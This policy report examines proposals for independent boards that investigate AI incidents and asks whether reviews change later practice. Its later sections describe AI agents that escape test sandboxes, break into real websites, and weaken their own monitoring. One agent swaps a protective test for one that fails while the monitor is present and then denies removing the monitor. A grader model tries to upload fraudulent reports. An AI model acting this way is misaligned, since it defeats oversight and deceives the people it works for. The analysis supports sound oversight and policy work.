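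A smaller plan, for Utah, comes from the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme. Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can try out AI products with exemptions from some rules while officials watch. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes how officials, developers and industry experts would look for the root causes of incidents, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. The state would not need a subpoena law to begin, because it can already offer companies the exemptions they want. The plan's author, Michelle Sipics, thinks a wider system is still some way off. A company with a serious failure could leave the sandbox or never enter it.

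### Bills in Congress

Two bills would create a federal board. Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board with nearly the same structure as the NTSB: five members confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, no more than three from one party, and power to subpoena witnesses. It would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would study attacks, near misses and gaps in federal regulation, without assigning legal fault. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary system for anonymised reports of near misses.

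Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in the House on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the proposed board would sit within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation. The bill also sets rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material.

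| Proposal | What starts an inquiry | Access to evidence | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | A serious failure of an algorithm | On the NTSB model | Separate from developers and regulators | Public reports |
| Arnold and Llerena | Triggers that Congress defines | Compulsory | One federal agency with outside experts | Public, with some confidential material protected |
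| Ortega | Any event that weakens a national security case | Compulsory, including some access to the model's internal workings | A government agency that also orders repairs | Required changes go to all relevant developers |
| METR | The most serious incidents that companies log | By agreement, including models and training data | Outside researchers lead or review | Basic facts first, fuller findings after weeks or months |
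| Aspen plan for Utah | Direct harm from generative AI | Cooperation of companies in the sandbox | State officials work with developers and experts | Companies pledge to publish |
| Markey's bill | Major cyber incidents and near misses | Subpoena | Senate-confirmed members with fixed terms | Public findings and recommendations |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incidents, by majority vote | Under rules in the bill | Inside CISA | Recommendations, with regular oversight by Congress |

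Both bills treat AI failures as a kind of cyber incident, so they would suit the break-ins of 2026. Markey's board, however, would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and it might have to argue that Hugging Face falls within its remit. Neither board would have an obvious reason to investigate the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which involved no break-in but reached far more people. Shneiderman's proposal fits that case best because it concerns algorithms in general.

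Placing the ROOT CAUSE board in CISA could also create a conflict of interest. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, order a developer to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. If Congress passed both bills and CISA reacted too slowly to a runaway agent, CISA's own board would investigate. Congress ended the same kind of arrangement for transport in the 1970s, when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

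Neither board has been created, and the bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them. House Democrats have promised investigations and new rules for AI companies in the next Congress. Congress can also investigate without a board. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI a six-page letter demanding documents by 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He accused the company of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving, an issue METR had not been able to examine. A Senate subcommittee has more power to demand answers than an investigator the company invites, but it has few engineers and may lose interest after an election.

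### Counterparts in Britain and the European Union

Neither Britain nor the EU has a general investigation board for AI. Britain comes closest with self-driving cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving these vehicles and have legal powers to obtain evidence. Their purpose is to reduce future risk, not to establish blame. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027.

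England also has a Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which could examine an AI system that contributed to a patient's injury. It keeps most of what witnesses tell it confidential, so that a nurse can describe a mistake without handing evidence to an employer. In 2025 the government announced that it would move the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes. Investigators may find it harder to criticise the regulator if they work within it.

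The EU's AI Act relies on regulators. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and propose fines. It has stronger powers than the NTSB, but companies know that their answers to its questions may lead to a penalty. Developers of high-risk systems must investigate serious incidents themselves, and they must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

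Proposals for a board to investigate software failures predate today's AI. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, has argued for government IT accident boards for more than ten years. The columnist points out that Denmark created its railway accident board because steam trains were killing and maiming too many people. Britain has official investigators for ships, trains and aircraft, but after a serious IT failure nobody has to write a public report on how to avoid the next one.

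### Secrets and dangerous details

A board's public reports could reveal training methods that developers want to keep from competitors, and a full account of a cyberattack could help someone repeat it. The NTSB has long dealt with a similar conflict. The law forbids it to release recordings of pilots' voices, so it publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. AISI's report on its own incident left out sensitive details but gave readers enough to follow the causes. A board can usually leave out the commands an agent used and still explain that it found an unguarded route to the internet.

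Keeping the evidence safe is harder. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A federal board with records from every leading developer would attract more capable attackers. The board could leave models and training data on the developer's computers and examine them there, but it would then depend on the developer's staff to run the systems it was investigating. If an agent had taken over some of those systems, as happened at OpenAI, the board would also have to check that the records on them were genuine.

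### Few experts and fast releases

People who understand advanced models well can earn far more at the companies that build them than in government. One of the bills introduced with the ROOT CAUSE Act would let CISA recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories in a pilot programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a separate draft that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board with seats for both developers' technical experts and independent ones. Experts from developers would bring current knowledge, but if they vote on a rival's failure, the board will have the same conflict of interest as the Cyber Safety Review Board. The NTSB's party system seems safer, since company engineers explain the facts and leave the conclusions to others.

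Funding is probably a smaller obstacle than staffing. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, roughly half the NTSB's annual budget, and investigating incidents is only one of its several activities.

Even a well-staffed board could take few cases. If each investigation occupied five people for six months, a board with 50 investigators would complete 20 a year. It would therefore need published criteria for choosing cases and would have to leave most near misses to the companies' own reviews.

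A more serious objection is that investigations are slow. The Tempe inquiry took 20 months, and a developer that replaces its main model every four months would release five new ones in that time. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, made a similar point about regulation at a House hearing on 2 December, saying that a rule that takes two or three years to write may apply to a technology that has since changed.

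A board can partly address this by publishing in stages. The NTSB released its first facts about Tempe after two months, and METR suggests narrow early investigations for the same purpose. Some findings also stay relevant longer than others. A detail about how one model reasons may be out of date within weeks, but Uber's unchecked recordings and OpenAI's lack of clear rules on who could stop a test would still be useful warnings even if all the software involved had changed.

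The old model also has to remain available for testing, unlike the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and would let officials verify compliance through inspections and forensic reviews, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. This duty would begin only with an order, and the bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they offer to outsiders. A general duty to preserve evidence after any serious incident would help a board more, and storing a few sets of weights costs very little compared with training them.

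### Causes that nobody can read from a model

A metallurgist can often tell why an aircraft part broke by examining the fracture, but nobody can yet reliably explain a decision made by a large AI model. Ortega acknowledges this limit of current tools but still wants investigators to have some access to a model's internal workings, because this can speed up an investigation that mainly tests how the model behaves. A board might learn no more than Anthropic did when it looked for the root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

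Investigators can often establish what would have prevented the harm even when they cannot fully explain the model. They can find through replays that a warning reduces attacks, as Anthropic did, and learn from logs that nobody was monitoring. Similarly, in Tempe the NTSB could not read from the operator's brain why she looked at her phone, but it could still show that Uber gave her a monotonous job, removed her colleague and did not check on her.

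Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours new technology, told the same House hearing that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents stem from human decisions, since people designed the isolated environments, issued the credentials and started the runs. He was arguing for holding companies responsible under existing law, but his point also weakens the objection to a board, because investigators can examine all of those decisions through documents and interviews.

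### Who controls the board

A government can pressure investigators whose findings embarrass it or its allies. The Cyber Safety Review Board was easy to stop because it was created by presidential order and the homeland security secretary chose its members. An act of Congress would make an AI board harder to abolish, and fixed terms with a limit on the number of members from each party would make it harder to fill with loyalists.

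These protections are weaker than they once seemed. In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, before the end of his term, and he sued. That year it also proposed to end funding for the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents in much the same way. A president can also leave seats empty until too few members remain to vote. Congress could add some protection by letting career staff open inquiries and publish factual reports without a vote. The ROOT CAUSE Act instead requires a majority vote before each investigation. This would prevent a single member from targeting a company, but it would also let three of five members block an awkward case.

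Companies may also try to influence the board. A developer could cooperate generously with a friendly investigator and fight a critical one in court. With subpoena power, the board, unlike METR, would at least not depend on a company to invite it back.

### Liability

Staff who fear a lawsuit or a prosecution will say as little as they can, so both bills keep the board from assigning legal fault. But a plaintiff's lawyer could still use the facts the board publishes, such as a timeline, against the company. To give witnesses less reason to stay silent, lawmakers could also bar courts from using statements that employees make to the board, while leaving the company's original logs and emails available to people who were harmed.

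Criminal law complicates the board's interviews. Under the main US law against hacking, prosecutors have to show that someone specifically intended to enter a computer without permission, but in many of the recent cases nobody had asked the agents to do so. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether to rely on that law, on consumer protection rules or on new legislation. Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. Such a law would need separate rules for what people tell the board, because an engineer who might go to prison has good reason to refuse an interview with any investigator.

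Burlison and Chilson prefer to enforce existing laws before adding new ones (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Courts and regulators can make a careless company pay, and that prospect may make other companies more careful. But most lawsuits settle, often with the evidence sealed, and courts have no duty to tell other developers what to change. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, more than a year and a half before the NTSB explained how it happened.

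## Whether reviews change later practice

The NTSB's findings about the Tempe crash could prevent another death only if companies and regulators acted on them. People who defend reviews of AI failures assume that organisations study their failures, that they adopt the lessons, and that similar failures then become rarer. The last assumption is the hardest to establish. In the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Homendy writes that the board's full impact is difficult to quantify because the board measures success in injuries and deaths that do not occur.

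### Why fewer failures are hard to prove

A good review often makes the record look worse at first. OpenAI's list of known incidents grew in the autumn of 2026 largely because its staff were searching months of old logs. Most of the listed behaviour happened before August, but someone who only counted the entries could conclude that the August safeguards had failed.

If OpenAI's agents behave better next year, nobody will be able to credit the review alone, because other things are changing at the same time. OpenAI introduced its new safeguards partly because of Astra's abilities, and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that many of the company's methods for improving alignment were in development well before the attack.

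Chance can also make a review look effective, because organisations usually order one after an unusually bad period. Suppose the online shop gets four complaints about wrong promises in an average month. It will get nine or more in a month about once every four years by chance alone. If the manager orders a review after such a month, complaints will probably fall back to about four even if the review changes nothing.

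Serious failures may also be too rare for anyone to tell whether they have become less common. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs. If its new safeguards halved that rate, Anthropic would need roughly two million runs before the change and another two million after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from random variation by the usual statistical standard. Those runs would be expected to produce about 45 break-ins before the change and 23 after it.

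An organisation can learn more by testing a repair on the old failure. OpenAI reran its hacking test with the standing instructions and supporting software that its public models have, and found that these could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. This is good evidence that the protection works in that test. It also means that OpenAI already had a useful protection for customers' use but had not applied it to its own most dangerous experiments.

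### What happens to transport recommendations

Since 1967 the NTSB has issued more than 15,000 safety recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted over 80% of them. This is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone. But every recommendation counts equally in that figure. If 40 of 50 recommendations are for clearer manuals and ten are for expensive equipment, recipients can reach 80% without buying any of the equipment.

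The collision near Washington in January 2025 involved an expensive recommendation that the NTSB has made since 2008, that aircraft use ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots nearby aircraft. The FAA does not require it, although since 2020 it has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out.

The NTSB (2026) simulated what the airliner's pilots would have heard with a receiver that gave spoken alerts. The first alert, 59 seconds before the collision, would have given the helicopter's direction and its distance of three miles. A second would have come 35 seconds before the collision. The pilots would have known where to look, but nobody can be certain that they would have avoided the helicopter.

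The board's recommendations after the crash met with very different responses. In March 2025 it issued urgent recommendations about helicopter flights near the airport, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. One official could restrict a helicopter route, whereas requiring ADS-B In takes a rule that makes thousands of aircraft owners buy equipment.

The NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations, and Congress took up several of them. In February 2026 the board refused to support a House bill, the ALERT Act, partly because it did not fully require ADS-B In. A month later the board said a revised version would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried it out (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026). By then 18 years had passed since the original recommendation and more than a year since 67 people had died, and the House and Senate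 still had to reconcile their bills.

### Collecting reports and learning from them

Hospitals show how an organisation can gather reports without learning much from them. In *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015), Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared reporting systems with other ways of finding errors and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 looked at what followed from the reports. Some hospitals had changed how they worked, but the review found little evidence that patients' outcomes had improved or that managers had dealt with the deeper causes.

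This should concern AI developers and lawmakers who treat a growing database as a sign of progress. Reporting may still be useful, since improvements in rare outcomes are hard to detect in hospitals too.

The evidence is stronger for discussing failures than for filing them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined 46 samples in which people reviewed their own recent performance. On average, participants did about 25% better than control groups. Their lessons were easier to apply than those from a postmortem at an AI company, because participants usually repeated a similar task themselves. A company has to pass the lesson to people who did not attend the review, and they have to remember it months later when working with a different model.

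### Promises after the GPT-4o update

After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, it made several promises, including one to test for sycophancy. By its own account, it kept that one. Its GPT-5 safety report, published that August, included a sycophancy test on which the new model's score was about a third of GPT-4o's.

The promise to let bad behaviour block a launch was tested most clearly in September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests reportedly showed more deception than in earlier models. The 2025 postmortem may have contributed to this decision, but it came 17 months earlier, and a much more serious incident happened in between. In July, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 even though outside evaluators had found evidence that it concealed its behaviour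 in tests. The company can now stop a launch because of a model's behaviour, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

The promises about volunteer trials and announcing subtle updates are harder to check. People outside OpenAI cannot tell whether the company made changes that it did not announce.

The forum essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* counts the GPT-4o update as the first of at least three separate failures in how OpenAI trains its models to behave. The Hugging Face attack supports part of that criticism. In 2025, OpenAI's scoring rewarded flattery. During a 2026 training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behavior. The company had adopted a test for sycophancy but was slower to apply the broader lesson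 that a model learns whatever its scoring happens to reward.

### Safeguards after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report lists most of its fixes under "Changes made", but several were unfinished when the report came out on 26 August. OpenAI was still developing the tool for halting tests across the company and the framework for deciding which behaviour staff must escalate.

Most of the cases OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened before these changes, so they don't show whether the new safeguards work. At least four failures came later. One was the escape of 20 September, which breached the new isolation and continued beyond the 30-minute deadline for pausing. On 6 October, according to Forlini, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

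The other two concerned the monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates them to 3 and 6 October. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to build tests from comments in the company's chat system and told it not to post anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent initially concluded that this ban did not cover safety alerts, then concluded that it did. Its helper agent emptied the list of alert recipients, so nobody was told about the problems the monitor continued to record.

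In the second case, an agent had to copy part of a program from an existing example. It already had an instruction never to disable the monitor, but weakened this to "as appropriate" when it passed the job to a helper. The example had no monitor, so the agents removed the one in the user's program. When the user asked, the main agent denied removing it.

Outside testers had looked at similar weaknesses two months earlier, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reports that they found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents and a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI has described several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. The public summary is too general to show whether the agents in October used a weakness that the testers had reported.

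OpenAI later said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary.

After the October cases, OpenAI specifically instructed its automatic reviewer of agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer was already supposed to stop agents from getting around security measures, but evidently that general instruction was not enough. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each type of work, and to automatically end any work that falls short.

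Detection seems to have become faster. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach in June, while its monitors flagged the September escape within minutes. But this comparison is biased in favor of recent months, because the recent failures known in early December are only those that somebody found quickly. If an agent did something in October that OpenAI will take 100 days to discover, nobody will hear of it until January.

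### Changes at Anthropic and the UK's AISI

Anthropic's first lesson was that its July search had missed the fourth break-in because it relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. In the wider search described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on the method, though four cases can't show how often it misses one.

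Anthropic also introduced a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or signs of unexpected internet access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delays OpenAI had in July and September, when people hesitated for hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation can contain these faults but does not remove them.

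After its own incident, the UK's AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests in real time and reconsidering how it designs them before resuming. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it has made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and can resume most of its testing.

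The table traces the main promises up to early December 2026.

| Promised change | Status | What followed | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: bad behaviour can block a launch | Adopted | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | OpenAI; the cancellation was public |
| OpenAI: test for sycophancy | Adopted | Results published for GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: volunteer trials, notice of subtle updates | Unknown | Outsiders cannot see unannounced changes | Nobody |
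| OpenAI: monitor advanced training and tests | Partly adopted | Wide coverage, but agents weakened monitoring in October | OpenAI; outsiders tested an earlier version |
| OpenAI: isolate models from the internet | Partly adopted | Escape of 20 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: pause within 30 minutes unless the alert is false | Partly adopted | Deadline missed on 20 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: define who can stop and restart work | Unknown | No public account of who has the authority | Nobody |
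| Anthropic: block escapes in real time | Adopted | Tests resumed in August | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: new rules for outside testers | Unknown | Rules announced; compliance not public | Nobody |
| UK AISI: three changes before resuming | Adopted | Most testing resumed | AISI |

Nearly every "adopted" in the table is based on a report by the organisation that made the promise. The claims may still be true, and OpenAI disclosed the failures that count against it. But no outsider has published a retest of any of the repaired failures.

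### Whether lessons travel

Anthropic reacted quickly to OpenAI's experience. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests because its review had found signs of internet access. The UK's AISI had the same public warning, but on 28 July it was still running a hacking test with internet access switched on. OpenAI didn't publish its detailed report until a month later, so AISI may not have known how similar the two situations were.

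Information spread less well through the company that supplied many of the tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the testing firm in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that in OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website because the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's four break-ins had a similar cause, and the first happened in January. If someone had noticed it then and told Irregular, the firm might have prevented the other three at Anthropic and perhaps the incidents at its other customers.

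A shared supplier can spread repairs as widely as faults. Anthropic now wants outside testers to use sandboxes without internet access, monitor continuously, and have the model look for flaws under close supervision before a test begins. Testers should also check that each task is possible. This last rule addresses a cause of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic had also seen one of its own models accidentally make a task impossible. Anthropic drew on OpenAI's evidence as well as its own when it strengthened isolation. If Irregular applies these rules to all its work, its other customers will benefit even if they haven't read either company's postmortem.

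Public databases have done less to spread lessons. McGregor started his in 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes. He wanted companies and governments to contribute their own records, but eight years later he writes that this shared system has not developed as he hoped. The databases do show that types of failure recur, but not whether they recur less often after somebody has studied them. One reason, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem, is that nobody has settled whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. For example, after the posts on the German wiki came to light, IT Pro reported that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten other websites. A database could record these as one more failure or as ten.

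### Repairs and the next launch

After a failure, a company can agree on fixes and then gradually drop them in later releases, without anyone deciding to abandon the lesson. Adding ten questions to the online shop's test takes a few minutes of computing, but having an employee read 20 conversations every Friday takes an hour of their time, so a busy manager will drop the reading first. If a company introduces 20 safeguards after a failure and drops 5% of the remaining ones at each monthly release, about 11 will be left after a year.

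After a serious incident, a company may accept delays and large expenses. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and took on an expensive monitoring system. In September, two months after the attack, it also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). A better test of whether the lesson lasts will come when a rival releases a stronger model and no recent incident is in the news.

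Engineers usually protect a fix by adding an automatic test that fails if someone removes the fix. The program in the second October case had such a test, but the agents replaced it with one that failed if the monitor was present. As agents write more of a company's code, they can remove safeguards during routine work without any manager choosing speed over safety. Tests that protect important fixes should therefore be stored where the agents doing the work cannot edit them.

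### Making changes bind

The mildest way to press an organisation to act on a review is to set a deadline for a public reply. The Department of Transportation already has such a deadline for NTSB recommendations, and the NTSB reports unacceptable responses to Congress each year. A similar rule could require OpenAI to answer each of METR's findings publicly and say when it will fix the problem. OpenAI could still refuse to act, as the FAA's long resistance on ADS-B In shows, but it would have to give reasons that others could challenge.

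An audit tests whether the company did what it promised. METR and Redwood could retry their old attacks on OpenAI's repaired monitoring system, which should take far less time than finding the weaknesses did. The company might fix only the exact faults already identified, so auditors should also try new variations of the attacks. They would need continued access, which currently depends on OpenAI's permission.

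Unlike replies and audits, conditions on release or on resuming work give teams under time pressure a reason to finish repairs. A team that cannot launch until its monitor works, for example, will want to finish the monitor quickly. AISI set itself conditions of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of OpenAI's research jobs also had to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. The weakness is that the organisation usually decides for itself whether it has met the condition, as OpenAI did before its mistaken restart of 7 July.

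Law can bind companies that would otherwise refuse to change. Aviation offers a rough comparison. A rule requires aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position through ADS-B, but the ADS-B receivers that the NTSB wanted remained optional. AI companies can still choose whether to follow most of the official lessons from 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that three US government bodies published ten practices in October for handling agents that break their operators' controls. These include sending any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway and attacking new controls before relying on them. A Senate bill introduced in September would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report certain security incidents within 72 hours, but this is a reporting requirement, and the bill had not passed.

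Lawmakers could require a developer to publish a dated repair plan after a serious incident, keep the affected work paused until an outsider has retested the repair, and repeat the test after the next major release. Engineers would still choose the repair, since a law that prescribes a particular one may soon be out of date. But they could not quietly drop it to meet a launch date.
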